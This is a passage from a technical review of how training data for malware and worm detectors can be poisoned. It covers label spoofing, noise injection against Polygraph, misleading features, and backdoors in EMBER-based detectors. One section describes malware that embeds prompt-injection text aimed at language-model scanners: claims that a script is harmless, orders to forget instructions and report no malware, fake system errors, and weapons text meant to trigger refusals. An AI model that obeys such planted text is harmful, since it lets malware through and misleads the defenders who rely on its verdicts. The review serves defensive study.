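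| Neural network, Drebin | 1% | 90.3 ± 1.0 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | 85.7 ± 1.9 | 77.7 ± 3.8 | 56.6 ± 14.8 | 46.7 ± 17.1 |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 0.1% | 60.0 ± 9.2 | 56.4 ± 8.5 | 56.0 ± 7.1 | 53.0 ± 9.1 | 50.1 ± 9.9 | 40.8 ± 12.0 |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 1% | 85.8 ± 1.2 | 85.0 ± 1.2 | 84.9 ± 1.1 | 84.7 ± 1.2 | 83.5 ± 1.3 | 80.5 ± 2.0 |
| Random forest, MalScan | 0.1% | 67.8 ± 3.4 | 66.0 ± 10.0 | 66.4 ± 7.5 | 67.0 ± 5.6 | 62.8 ± 6.8 | 56.2 ± 8.4 |
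| Random forest, MalScan | 1% | 88.4 ± 1.7 | 88.5 ± 1.2 | 88.2 ± 1.3 | 87.6 ± 1.5 | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 81.6 ± 2.2 |

Harmless apps with malicious labels made the detectors miss malware because the researchers held the false positive rate fixed. A poisoned detector gives higher scores to harmless apps, so keeping false alarms at the old level requires a higher cut-off, and some malware then falls below it. An operator who cares more about catching malware could hold the true positive rate fixed instead, but would then get more false alarms. With the true positive rate held at 95%, a 1% poisoning share raised the false positive rate from 1.7% to 2.2% for the linear model, from 0.6% to 0.7% for the boosted trees and from 2.1% to 2.8% for the neural network. At a 20% share, the rates were 12.0%, 3.0% and 13.9% respectively.

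According to the study's abstract, 1% poisoned samples are enough for denial of service, meaning a detector too poor to use. The table gives little support for that. At a false positive rate of 1%, no model's true positive rate fell by more than 2 points, and the MalScan forest's did not fall at all. The only large drop was the neural network's 11.6 points at the stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, which is less than the standard deviation of 13.5 points between runs. Performance at 0.1% is also hard to measure precisely, because the test set held about 4,150 benign apps. That allows only about four false alarms, so a few unusual apps can shift the cut-off.

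Larger shares of poison clearly damaged some models, and the choice of model mattered as much as the amount. At 5%, the neural network caught 77.7% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, down from 90.3%. But 5% means 1,643 spoofed apps, and the boosted trees lost only 1.4 points at the same share and false positive rate.

A much smaller attack was enough to cause a false alarm on one chosen program. The researchers picked the TikTok app and added a few variants of it to the training data with malicious labels. At a 1% false positive rate, five variants (0.015% of the training set) made every model except the neural network flag the genuine app in every run. The neural network flagged it in 80% of runs. Detection of real malware stayed about the same.

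At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the linear model never flagged the app, even with 1,000 variants. The boosted trees did not flag it with five variants, but did so in 30% of runs with ten and in every run with 500. The neural network flagged it in 20% to 60% of runs, with no clear trend. The two forests were the most vulnerable, flagging the app in 90% and 80% of runs after only five variants. An operator can therefore reduce the risk by choosing a strict cut-off, but some models then miss much more malware.

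The researchers created the TikTok variants as rows of numbers. For Drebin, each variant had the app's own features plus one more, and for the other two feature sets, they increased one value by 0.1. They describe how an attacker could make similar changes to real apps by adding code that never runs, but they did not build those apps or submit them for labelling. The upload test shows that altered apps get the malicious label, and the simulation shows what five such labels could do, but nobody tested the whole attack from upload to false alarm. Duplicate removal of the kind Joyce and colleagues used may also discard the five near-copies.

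Lan and colleagues also tried a defence that checks each label against the labels of the 3 or 11 most similar samples. At a false positive rate of 1%, it barely helped against 100 TikTok variants, and the attack still succeeded in at least 90% of runs on every model. The variants resemble one another and all have the same label, so each one's label matches those of its neighbours. At the strict setting, the check with 11 neighbours stopped the attack on the boosted trees but cut their true positive rate from 86.8% to 69.3%. It harmed some detectors even when there was no poison to remove, and the MaMaDroid forest's true positive rate fell from 58.9% to 12.1%.

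### Sandboxes and human analysts

A sandbox is an isolated machine that runs a suspicious file and records what it does. Labelling apps by their behaviour in a sandbox should expose most spoofed apps, because the inserted file does nothing when the app runs. However, Lan and colleagues mention that some apps check for tampering and may behave differently if they find it.

The sandbox is weaker against malware that conceals its behaviour. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) analyses a prototype that checked six places for signs of a virtual machine, including the processor, the disk and the network adapter, and stopped if it was not running from the folder its author expected. The Apple spyware that SentinelLABS analysed gets its settings from its operator when it starts. The captured copy came without them, so the analysts had to work from the code alone.

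A pipeline that labels a file benign because nothing happened in the sandbox would put such programs in the benign data. It is better to leave a file unlabeled after an uneventful run. For captured network attacks, the corresponding check is whether the exploit succeeded.

A human analyst can recognise a harmless app with a foreign file inside if they open it. Lan and colleagues made this less likely by inserting only file types that are common in ordinary apps. They argue that the volume of uploaded files makes manual checking practically impossible.

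The simulated analyst in *More Is Never Less* labels about 8.5% of each month's apps. If the choice were random, five planted variants would have about a 64% chance of all escaping examination, while an attacker who planted 328 files could expect the analyst to open about 28. The choice is usually not random, so the true chance could be higher or lower for a given attack. But manual labelling clearly protects better against bulk attacks than against a few files aimed at one program.

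### Language models as labellers

Some pipelines now give a language model the text extracted from a file and ask for a verdict. The model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together and cannot reliably separate them. An attacker can therefore write sentences into the file that the model may treat as instructions, a technique called prompt injection. The model could then label the file benign, which a honeypot's default rule never does.

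*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces the practice through 84 malware samples that the security company Cisco Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest was a short script that lets an outsider control a computer. Its opening comment told AI systems that the script only generated prime numbers and needed no analysis. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared in nine other scripts from at least four authors. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its spread shows that malware authors expect AI analysis but doesn't show that the comment works.

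Tests of such text have given mixed results. The prototype that Check Point Research studied in June 2025 contained text instructing the model to forget its instructions and report that it had detected no malware. It failed on both OpenAI models the researchers tried, o3 and GPT-4.1. Fetterman reports that in later work, the best techniques swayed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

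A 35% success rate is less of a problem for someone poisoning a training set, who can send more files, than for someone who needs one particular file to go unnoticed. If the same rate applied to labels, an attacker who wanted 100 malicious files in the benign data would have to send about 290. The files would also have to pass every other check, and a second labelling method would remove many of them.

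Other malware authors have tried to make the model refuse to answer. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, describes a version of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through shared software packages. Its file began with text about weapons, meant to trigger the safety filter around the model before any analysis reached the user. Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the file to several models. Anthropic's Claude refused however he submitted it. Google's Gemini refused when he used its programming interface but identified the malware when he used its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the file to the end and reported both the malicious code and the planted text.

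The trick therefore worked on some services, at least in June 2026. In the blocked cases, the model often started to describe the suspicious code before the filter replaced its answer. Cohen tested only one file and expects the results to change as companies adjust their filters.

Two other groups have used similar text, but the published reports do not establish that it worked. SentinelLABS found 38 fake system messages in Apple-device spyware that it links to North Korea. The messages reported expired sessions, full disks and other failures, apparently so that an AI tool would abandon its analysis. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon, which models are known to decline.

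All these malware authors seem to have wanted to evade detection, and none of the reports checks whether a manipulated verdict reached a training set. The effect on training would depend on how the pipeline handles a refusal. If it counts a refusal as a clean result, the malware enters the benign data. If it discards the file, the detector loses an example of current malware, which is another case of bias by omission. Cohen recommends sending refused files to other tools or to a person.

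He also advises treating the planted text as evidence against the file, and Fetterman points out that such text has to be readable, so a scanner can always find it. This is sensible advice for blocking files, but it has a drawback for labelling training data, because anyone can paste the same sentences into a harmless program. A pipeline that labels every file with such text malicious would give attackers another way to spoof labels, and an easier one than hiding known malware among an app's images. An operator can block these files at once but keep them out of the training set until someone has checked what the rest of the program does.

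## Testing whether correctly labelled samples can still mislead

Labelling every sample correctly would stop label spoofing, but the attacker would still decide what the samples contain. The research closest to this problem dates from the 2000s and concerns worms, programs that spread by themselves between vulnerable machines. A fast worm can spread faster than human analysts can respond, so researchers built systems that collected suspicious traffic, often from honeypots, and automatically wrote detection rules from it. Whoever released a worm therefore also supplied the training data for the rules meant to stop it.

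### How Polygraph wrote signatures

A signature in these systems is a rule that flags a network flow (the data sent over one connection) if it contains certain byte patterns. Early systems looked for one long string that all the suspicious flows shared. One of them, Honeycomb, treated everything sent to its simulated honeypots as suspicious. A polymorphic worm re-encodes itself for every victim, so its flows share no such string.

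Newsome, Karp and Song pointed out in *Polygraph* (2005) that even a polymorphic worm cannot vary its whole request. The request has to follow the network protocol far enough to reach the flaw, and it usually has to contain one of a few addresses that redirect the attacked program. They examined more than fifteen software flaws and found that nearly all required some fixed bytes. These pieces are often only two or three bytes long, too short to identify a worm on their own, so Polygraph combines several.

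Polygraph starts from two pools of flows, one suspicious and one innocuous. A separate component, the flow classifier, sorts traffic into the pools. Newsome and colleagues left its design open, noting that earlier systems had used honeypots or scan detection, and assumed that it would sometimes be wrong. Polygraph then extracts the byte strings that recur in the suspicious pool and builds three kinds of signature from them:

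- A conjunction signature contains every string that all the suspicious flows share. A flow matches only if it contains all of them, in any order.
- A subsequence signature also requires the strings to appear in a fixed order.
- A Bayes signature gives each string a score, which is higher the more common the string is in suspicious flows compared with innocuous ones. It flags a flow if the scores of the strings present add up to more than a threshold. Polygraph sets the threshold to miss as few suspicious flows as possible without flagging more than a permitted share of the innocuous pool.

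In a test with a worm that exploited the Apache web server, three samples were enough to produce signatures that caught every later copy. Out of 125,301 ordinary web requests, the subsequence signature wrongly flagged about one, the conjunction signature three and the Bayes signature ten. A signature based on the longest single string the samples shared would have flagged 92.5% of the requests, because that string was part of the normal web protocol.

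Innocuous flows in the suspicious pool are called noise. Even one can mean that a worm's fixed strings no longer appear in every flow in the pool. Polygraph therefore sorts the suspicious flows into clusters before it builds conjunction and subsequence signatures. It repeatedly merges the two clusters whose joint signature would match the fewest innocuous flows, and stops when the signature from any further merge would match too many.

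Polygraph worked well against noise drawn at random from ordinary traffic. With five worm flows among fifty noise flows (91% noise), it still generated conjunction and subsequence signatures that detected the worm. Its Bayes signatures worked until noise exceeded 80%, because Polygraph left out any string found in less than a fifth of the suspicious flows.

### Fake flows sent alongside real ones

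An attacker can choose the noise that enters a pool of suspicious traffic. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues simulated a worm that sends each victim two flows, the real attack and a harmless fake, so that half the pool is noise. The fake has the same protocol text and some of the same random strings as the worm copy it accompanies, but not the bytes the exploit needs.

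Two real copies of the worm share its fixed bytes, while each copy shares random strings with its own fake. The random strings are longer, so they are even rarer in ordinary traffic. Polygraph's clustering chooses the merger with the rarer shared strings, so it pairs each copy with its fake instead of another real copy. The resulting signature requires random strings that later copies of the worm will not contain.

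To mislead Bayes signatures, the attacker also gives the fakes overlapping fragments of a string that occurs in 5% to 20% of ordinary requests. Each fragment gets its own score, so an ordinary request that contains the whole string gets the sum of their scores and ranks above the worm. In one test, a threshold low enough to catch the worm also flagged 11.74% of the innocuous pool.

Perdisci and colleagues repeated the attack with two sets of such strings. The table gives the percentage of runs in which Polygraph failed to produce a useful signature. The researchers counted a Bayes signature as useless if it could not catch the worm without flagging more than 1% of innocuous flows.

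| String set | Fake flows per worm flow | Conjunction | Subsequence | Bayes | All three failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (45 runs) | 1 | 73.3 | 60.0 | 100 | 44.4 |
| First (45 runs) | 2 | 88.9 | 73.3 | 100 | 62.2 |
| Second (20 runs) | 1 | 65 | 40 | 90 | 20 |
| Second (20 runs) | 2 | 95 | 90 | 100 | 85 |

Chosen noise is far more harmful than random noise. At 50% of the pool, it defeated the Bayes signatures in at least 90% of runs, although they had tolerated up to 80% random noise. But Polygraph's designers recommended generating all three kinds of signature and using whichever performed best. Against an operator who did that, one fake per worm flow failed in most runs, and the attacker needed two, which raised the noise to two thirds, to succeed in most. The experiments also used a reimplementation of Polygraph, because the original software was not public, and the pools contained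 only five copies of the worm.

The attack works only if the flow classifier puts the fakes in the suspicious pool. Perdisci and colleagues explain why each of the usual classification methods would put them there. A plain network of honeypots, or honeynet, stores whatever it receives, and the fake reaches the same machine as the worm at about the same time.

A double honeynet ignores the first fake but records later ones. Its first layer consists of real machines. After a worm infects one of them, the system redirects the machine's outgoing traffic to a second layer of simulated honeypots, and it stores only this traffic. The fake that arrives with the worm infects nothing, so the system ignores it. But the worm infects the machine and then sends out its own pairs of worm and fake, and the second layer records both.

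Scan detection marks a sender as suspicious once it has contacted too many unused addresses. Everything it sends afterwards goes into the suspicious pool, including the fakes. A classifier that looks for unusual byte frequencies also fails to keep the fakes out, because a fake can consist largely of the worm's own bytes in a different order.

All four methods label a flow by its sender, its destination or its general appearance, and none checks whether the flow attacked anything. The fake flows are harmless, so labelling them "suspicious" is a mistake, much like a honeypot labelling a harmless program malicious by default. A more accurate labeller would exclude them.

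### Misleading features under true labels

Newsome, Karp and Song designed Polygraph, and their 2006 paper *Paragraph* describes attacks on it that succeed even if every training sample is correctly labelled. In one, a worm carries features it does not need. Every copy is a real attack, and the classifier rightly places it in the suspicious pool. But a conjunction signature requires every feature the training samples share, so it may include the unnecessary ones, and later copies can evade the signature by leaving those out.

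In the randomised version of the attack, the attacker chooses *a* spurious features and includes each one in each copy with probability *p*. Suppose the system learns from *s* copies.

1. A particular spurious feature appears in all *s* copies with probability *p*^*s*.
2. The signature will therefore contain about *a* × *p*^*s* spurious features.
3. A new copy matches only if it has all of these, which happens with probability *p* raised to that number.

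The expected miss rate is therefore

F = 1 − *p*^(*a* *p*^*s*)

The derivation uses the average number of spurious features in the signature as if it were the actual number. Averaging over the possible numbers instead gives 1 − (1 − *p*^*s*(1 − *p*))^*a*, which differs by about a tenth of a percentage point in the example below.

The attacker has to balance two effects. If *p* is low, few spurious features appear in every training sample, so few enter the signature. If *p* is very close to 1, many enter it, but nearly every new copy has them too and still matches. Setting the derivative of F to zero gives the best value, *p* = e^(−1/*s*), where e is about 2.718. At that value *p*^*s* equals 1/e, and the formula simplifies to

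F = 1 − e^(−*a*/(e*s*))

With *a* = 400 and *s* = 100, the best *p* is about 0.990, the signature contains about 147 spurious features, and it misses 77% of new copies. With *s* = 1,000 and the best *p* for that number, it misses 14%. An attacker has to commit to one value of *p* before knowing how many samples the defender will collect, and the choice matters a good deal, as the formula's predictions for *a* = 400 show:

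| Training samples | *p* = 0.900 | *p* = 0.995 | *p* = 0.999 | Best *p* for that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 85% | 33% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% | 77% |
| 500 | 0% | 15% | 22% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

Newsome and colleagues checked the formula with a real exploit for a small web server. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, so they turned the padding into 400 two-byte features without making the exploit longer. They trained signatures on different numbers of copies and tested each signature on 1,000 new copies. The miss rates matched the formula's prediction.

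At the attacker's best *p*, the miss rate depends only on the ratio of *a* to *s*. If the defender collects twice as many samples, the attacker needs twice as many spurious features for the same effect. Adding them is easy if they are padding, but the signature still improves as long as samples keep arriving.

The other version of the attack uses no randomness. Every copy starts with all *a* features, so the first signature requires all of them. Once that signature is in use, the worm drops one feature and evades detection until the system captures a changed copy and updates the signature. The worm then drops another. If each new signature needs one new sample, the signatures catch nothing until the system has collected *a* samples. The attacker must find out when a new signature is in use, but loses little by reacting late.

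Polygraph's clustering does not help against either version. When it splits the worm's copies among several clusters, each cluster's signature requires more coincidental features, so the signatures miss even more copies of the worm.

### From missed samples to infected machines

Newsome and colleagues used a simple model to estimate the damage the delay would cause. In the model, one million vulnerable machines are scattered among about 4.3 billion internet addresses (2^32), and the defender monitors 1,000 addresses. The worm contacts addresses at random. The model favours the defender, who recognises every captured copy correctly and distributes a new signature instantly.

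Between one capture and the next, the worm contacts about 4.3 million addresses. If no signature stops it, it reaches any given vulnerable machine in that time with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Each capture that leaves the signature useless therefore costs about 0.1% of the machines not yet infected. An ordinary polymorphic worm, for which the researchers allow five captures, infects 4,990 machines, or 0.5%. A worm that drops 400 features one at a time needs 400 captures and infects

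1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 33%

of them. The randomised version, with *p* = 0.999, reaches 30.5%.

The result depends heavily on how many addresses the defender monitors. With 10,000 instead of 1,000, the same calculation gives about 4% for the worm that drops features. The result also depends on speed, because a worm can do its damage in the time it takes to collect a few hundred samples, whereas a criminal who sells ordinary malware may need to stay undetected for months. The study simulated attackers and defenders rather than observing them, since no system of this kind was in wide use when it appeared.

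### Attacking detectors that add up evidence

Adding spurious features to a worm does not defeat Polygraph's Bayes signatures, which do not require any particular feature. If the added features never occur in innocuous traffic, copies that carry them score higher and are, if anything, easier to detect. The threshold does not change, because Polygraph sets it mainly by the innocuous pool. Copies without the features get the worm's original score, so the signature still catches them.

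That protection depends on how the operator chooses the threshold. Newsome and colleagues show that the attack would work again if the operator set the threshold as high as possible while still catching every suspicious sample. The spurious features would raise the training samples' scores, and the threshold would rise with them, so a copy without those features would score below it.

A different attack does work, again with correctly labelled samples. The attacker picks features that tend to occur together in a small but significant share of ordinary requests, such as 5%. Each worm copy carries only a fraction of these features, chosen at random. The Bayes learner treats features as independent, so it counts each one as separate evidence of a worm. An ordinary request that has all of them then scores higher than the worm, which has only some.

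Let *q* be the share of ordinary requests that contain a given chosen feature, and *w* the share that contain the worm's true patterns. Each chosen feature multiplies a flow's score by *b*/*q*, and the true patterns multiply it by about 1/*w*. An ordinary request with all *a* features therefore outranks the worm if *q* is smaller than *b* and

(*q*/*b*)^(*a*(1 − *b*)) ≤ *w*

With ten features, *b* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.05, the left side is (1/6)^7, or about 3.6 in a million. In the original Polygraph tests, the Apache worm's most distinctive string occurred in about 80 of every million ordinary requests, so the attack would have been easily feasible.

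The operator then has to accept false alarms on that 5% of requests or miss the worm, and collecting more samples doesn't help. Newsome and colleagues derived this result mathematically and calculated the values for which it holds, but did not test it on recorded traffic. Experiments by Perdisci and colleagues on Bayes signatures show that the same kind of overlap can make a threshold useless in practice, although they used fake flows to create it.

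The attacker can also plant samples in the innocuous pool ahead of time. The Polygraph paper proposed using traffic that was about a month old, so that an attacker could not fill the pool with a new worm's patterns in time. But the features the attacker chooses need not be related to the exploit, so the attacker can send harmless requests containing them long before finding a flaw to exploit, then wait until those requests are old enough to be trusted.

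### Confirming attacks by monitoring execution

The usual defence against fake flows is to run the vulnerable program on a captured flow and see whether the flow takes control of it. Newsome and Song's *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* presents TaintCheck, a tool for doing this. TaintCheck marks data from the network as untrusted, tracks it as the program copies and transforms it, and raises an alarm if the program is about to use it dangerously, such as by jumping to an address that came from the network. It works without source code, so it can monitor commercial software.

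Using TaintCheck as a labeller keeps out the fake samples in Perdisci and colleagues' attack, because they do not take control of anything. It does not stop spurious features, since the flows that carry them are real attacks. TaintCheck labels these flows correctly, and the learner then trains on all their contents, including the spurious features. *Paragraph* assumes a labeller this accurate for both of its attacks that rely on spurious features.

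To keep misleading features out of a signature, the defender has to use the monitoring for more than labelling samples. The execution record also shows which bytes of the request caused the program to fail, and a signature built only from those bytes would leave out padding that has no effect. *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* (Brumley, Newsome and colleagues, 2006) derives the signature from the flaw itself. It uses a sample attack to locate the flaw and then describes all the inputs that would exploit it. An attacker can add any features to the sample without changing that description.

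These methods are more demanding to operate because monitoring slows a server considerably and the defender has to run the vulnerable software, whereas a system that compares bytes can sit at a network gateway. Perdisci and colleagues add that such monitoring was largely limited to worms that attack applications and did not work against those that attack the operating system.

The approach is also harder to apply to captured files. An exploit has to trigger a particular flaw, which lets the defender separate necessary bytes from unnecessary ones. A malicious program has no single requirement like this. A sandbox can show that the program stole passwords, but many of the features a detector learns from, such as file size or the strings in the file, may have played no part in the theft.

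### How many mistakes an attacker can force

Polygraph might simply have been a poor algorithm, so Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) asked in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* how many mistakes an attacker could force on any algorithm that learns signatures from such patterns.

They suppose that the true signature requires *n* patterns and that the attacker can disguise each one among lookalikes, so that the learner has *r* equally plausible candidates for each. That leaves *r*^*n* possible signatures. Every label is true, the learner may use any kind of rule, and it learns the correct answer after every sample. Even so, the attacker can force any deterministic algorithm to make at least

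*n* log₂ *r*

mistakes. To see why, imagine a flow that contains half the candidates for one pattern and all the candidates for the others. It is malicious only if the true pattern is in the half that was included, and nothing the learner has seen so far settles that. Whichever answer it gives, there is a true signature that makes the answer wrong, and the mistake eliminates only half the candidates for one pattern. Random guessing lowers the guaranteed number to half as many on average.

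An existing algorithm, Winnow, comes close to this limit, making at most on the order of *n*(log *r* + log *n*) mistakes. The learner eventually finds the true signature because it stays the same and every mistake carries information.

Much depends on which mistakes the operator will tolerate. If the signature must never flag ordinary traffic, the attacker can force *n*(*r* − 1) missed attacks. If it must never miss an attack, the attacker can force *r*^*n* − 1 false alarms. With four true patterns and 100 lookalikes for each, *r* is 101 and there are 400 spurious patterns in all, the same number as in the worm example. The three limits are then:

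| What the operator will accept | Mistakes an attacker can force |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of mistake | At least 27 |
| No false alarms | At least 400 missed attacks |
| No missed attacks | At least 104 million false alarms |

The 400 missed attacks match the effect of the feature-dropping worm on Polygraph's conjunction signatures, which are an extreme case of avoiding false alarms. A better algorithm could therefore miss far fewer attacks. If it made only 27 mistakes, all of them missed attacks, the loss under the infection model above would be 2.7% of vulnerable machines instead of 33%.

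The attacker's power also shrinks if attacks look very different from normal traffic. Venkataraman and colleagues measure the overlap *d* as the largest fraction of the true patterns that occur together in ordinary traffic. If the operator needs correct verdicts only on attacks and on traffic that actually occurs, the number of mistakes the attacker can guarantee falls to the logarithm of *r* to base 1/*d* for a common class of detectors that add up weighted features. If *d* is 1/2 and *r* is 101, that is about 7. This is a minimum, and a particular algorithm may make more. The result also assumes that labels are accurate, so execution monitoring remains useful even though it cannot stop misleading features by itself.

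### What applies to present detectors

The formula for F is unsuitable for estimating the damage to a modern statistical detector, because it holds only if a single missing feature is enough to change the verdict. When one missing feature is not enough, the effect weakens quickly. Hamsa, a rival to Polygraph, stopped adding features to a signature once the signature was specific enough. Newsome and colleagues report that with 400 spurious features, *p* = 0.995 and 100 samples, Hamsa missed 5% of new copies, while Polygraph missed 70%. The full attack remains relevant for any pipeline that automatically writes exact-match rules from its captures.

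The attack that exploits overlap with ordinary traffic is a better guide, because it works against a detector that weighs evidence. For malware files, an assessor would look for features that a minority of legitimate programs share and that anyone can add to malware without breaking it. Later correct-label backdoors for malware detectors also depend on such features.

In the worm studies, the attacker wrote every real attack in the suspicious pool, but in a training set with many malware families, one attacker might supply 1% of the malicious samples. In the earlier example, each of ten features appears in 5% of benign files and 30% of the attacker's samples. This comparison assumes that other malware contains them as often as benign files do. If all the malicious samples came from the attacker, each feature would be six times as common in malware as in benign files, and a Bayes detector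 would multiply the odds that a file with all ten is malicious by about 60 million. At a 1% share, each feature would be only 1.05 times as common in malware as in benign files, and the ten together would multiply the odds by about 1.6.

This dilution may help explain why Dolejš and colleagues saw stable performance when they added altered malware with correct labels, though they did not test that explanation. Dilution protects less well where the detector learns from small groups of samples. A new malware family may be known only from a few dozen captures, and an attacker could have sent most of them. An operator can find such weak spots by calculating each sender's share of each family, each week's intake and the whole training set.

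Venkataraman and colleagues also extend the limits on learning beyond worm signatures, to any system that learns from properties an attacker can manipulate. But the theory assumes that the attacker controls every sample and their order, and it gives no estimate of how many convincing lookalikes exist for the features of a Windows or Android program. It is more useful as a warning about one-sided requirements. Many operators insist on very few false alarms, and tuning a detector that way gives an attacker more opportunity to make it miss malware.

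The worm studies also give a reason to keep old samples. Newsome and colleagues assume that each new signature is trained on all the samples collected so far, and warn that an attacker could otherwise prevent the system from ever learning the right one. If the system trained only on the latest batch, the worm could reuse spurious features that earlier batches had shown to be unnecessary. A short sliding window has the same weakness, because it discards the older, unmanipulated samples that would have shown the misleading features to be irrelevant.

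## Estimating how many poisoned samples are needed

An attacker who gets samples captured and suitably labelled still has to supply enough of them to change the detector. Published experiments have used anywhere from five files to more than 50,000, and no general formula gives the number needed for a particular pipeline. That number depends heavily on the attacker's goal, the model the defender trains, how much the attacker knows about that model, and how much a file can be changed before it stops working. For a large training set, it also matters whether the effect depends on the proportion of poisoned samples or their absolute number.

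### Planting a backdoor with harmless files

The best-known backdoor experiments on malware detectors date from 2020, so their figures show what the detectors of that time withstood. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) used EMBER, the predecessor of EMBER2024. EMBER's training set holds 300,000 malicious and 300,000 benign Windows programs, each described by 2,351 features. To plant the backdoor, the researchers added a pattern (a fixed combination of feature values) to some of the benign programs without changing their labels. They later added the same pattern to malware.

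To choose the pattern, they used SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a model's classification of a file. They added up the contributions over many files to find the most influential features, then picked values for them that already occurred in benign programs.

The table shows the percentage of marked malware that the detector still caught, averaged over five runs. The percentage starts at 100% because the researchers counted only malware that the clean detector recognised.

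| Model | Features in the pattern | 1,500 files (0.25%) | 3,000 files (0.5%) | 6,000 files (1%) | 12,000 files (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 4 | 65.9 | 55.9 | 40.3 | 20.1 |
| Boosted trees | 8 | 30.9 | 10.1 | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| Boosted trees | 16 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Neural network | 16 | not given | 21.0 | 36.8 | 53.8 |
| Neural network | 32 | not given | 13.2 | 20.4 | 28.3 |
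| Neural network | 128 | not given | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

Against boosted trees, a larger pattern can make up for fewer poisoned files. With a 16-feature pattern, 1,500 files did about as much damage as 6,000 files with an eight-feature pattern. The detector's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average.

Fooling the neural network took a larger pattern, and with patterns of 16 or 32 features, adding more poison made the attack weaker. When the researchers used a second method, which builds the pattern from values that occur together in real benign programs, the network still detected about 11% of malware marked with 16 features, whether they had planted 3,000 files or 12,000. An assessor therefore can't assume that an attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of poisoned files.

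Results for network traffic also depend on the model, and apparently on the features. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) attacked detectors trained to recognise a botnet in traffic recorded on a university network. The detectors use summaries of 30-second windows, such as the number of connections and the bytes sent, rather than the contents of the traffic. The researchers inserted a short series of connections into windows of benign traffic and later into botnet traffic.

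When at least 0.5% of the training data was marked, more than 80% of the marked botnet samples got past the boosted trees. Even at 0.1%, the success rate reached 70% with the best choice of features. The neural network was generally harder to evade, with success rates between about 40% and a little over 70%, depending on how the pattern was built.

They also tried the attack on a neural network whose features came from an auto-encoder, a model that learns to compress its input into a short summary. Only 1.3% of the marked samples got past the detector at a 0.5% poisoned share, 6.6% at 1%, and 63.4% at 10%. The features may not explain the whole difference, since this detector also received traffic in blocks of 100 connections instead of 30-second windows.

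### What a working file allows

The figures in the table assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in a benign program, but real programs are less flexible. Most EMBER features come from hashing, which sorts things like the strings in a file into a fixed number of counters, making it very hard to work out which change to the file would produce a given set of counts. Severi and colleagues could directly edit only 35 features. They kept 17 of these after dropping those that change as a side effect of changing others, such as the total number of sections (the blocks that make up a Windows program).

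With only these 17 features, poisoning 1% of the training set did much less damage, though the published results for boosted trees vary. In the runs the researchers later used to test defences, the detector still caught between 55.8% and 83.2% of marked malware, depending on how they chose the pattern. In another test, where the attacker could query the model but not inspect it, the detector caught 44.6% on average. The researchers report that raising the poisoned share to 2% brought the attacker limited to these features close to what the unrestricted one achieved with 1%.

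Limited knowledge alone weakened the attack less. An attacker who could edit every feature but had to work out the pattern on a different type of model still reduced the boosted trees' detection of marked malware by about 82% at a 1% share. One who had seen only a fifth of the training data did almost as well as one who had seen all of it. But when the researchers combined the 17-feature limit with a different model, a fifth of the data and a less conspicuous pattern, detection fell by only about 11% at a 1% share and 40% at 4%.

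They also tried to apply the patterns to real files, using 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs. The pattern designed for boosted trees fitted 75 of the harmless programs, and the one for the neural network fitted 67. Most failures occurred because a program was already larger than the file size the pattern required. If 75% of programs fit, an attacker who wants 6,000 marked programs has to start with about 8,000. Of the 100 malicious programs, 47 still behaved maliciously after being marked with the first pattern, and 44 with the second. An attacker who writes their own programs could avoid some of this waste by designing them to fit the pattern.

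Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, used a simpler pattern that works on nearly any Windows program: they added three extra sections, which the program ignores when it runs. Their aim was also narrower. They wanted to hide one particular malicious file, so they marked the benign programs most similar to it. They repeated this for 100 files from each of 234 malware families in EMBER and measured the average poisoning share required:

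| Highest detection rate the attacker accepts | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| 0% | 8.7% | 7.5% |

Complete evasion required marking under 4% of the training set in the best case. The average was 7.5% for the neural network, or 45,000 files, and 8.7% for boosted trees, or about 52,000. Shapira and colleagues say so many files were needed because the pattern affects only a few of the features. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

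The abstract describes a fall in detection from 99.23% to 0%. In the body of the paper, however, 99.23% is the success rate of a defence against a different attack, so it shouldn't be read as the detection rate before poisoning.

The researchers also tested real copies of WannaCry, a ransomware worm. At an 8% poisoning share, the detector missed all the marked copies. But the check they describe on the clean detector used unmarked copies. Adding sections can help malware evade a detector without any poisoning, so this test doesn't show how much of the effect came from the poison.

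The other attack, against whole malware families, needed fewer poisoned samples but was easier to notice. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, the boosted trees' average detection rate for the targeted family fell from 95% to 47%, and to 39% if the training data contained no examples of that family. Accuracy on the full test set fell from 98% to 95%. In this attack the researchers changed feature values freely, so some of the altered files might not have run.

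Shapira and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need a few million marked files to completely evade a real vendor's detector. They suggest that the attacker could upload the files through a botnet or hide the pattern in a popular code library, so that other developers' programs would carry it. With a library, the attacker can't choose which programs carry the pattern, and the attack worked less well when the researchers picked the benign files at random.

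### Which label the poison needs

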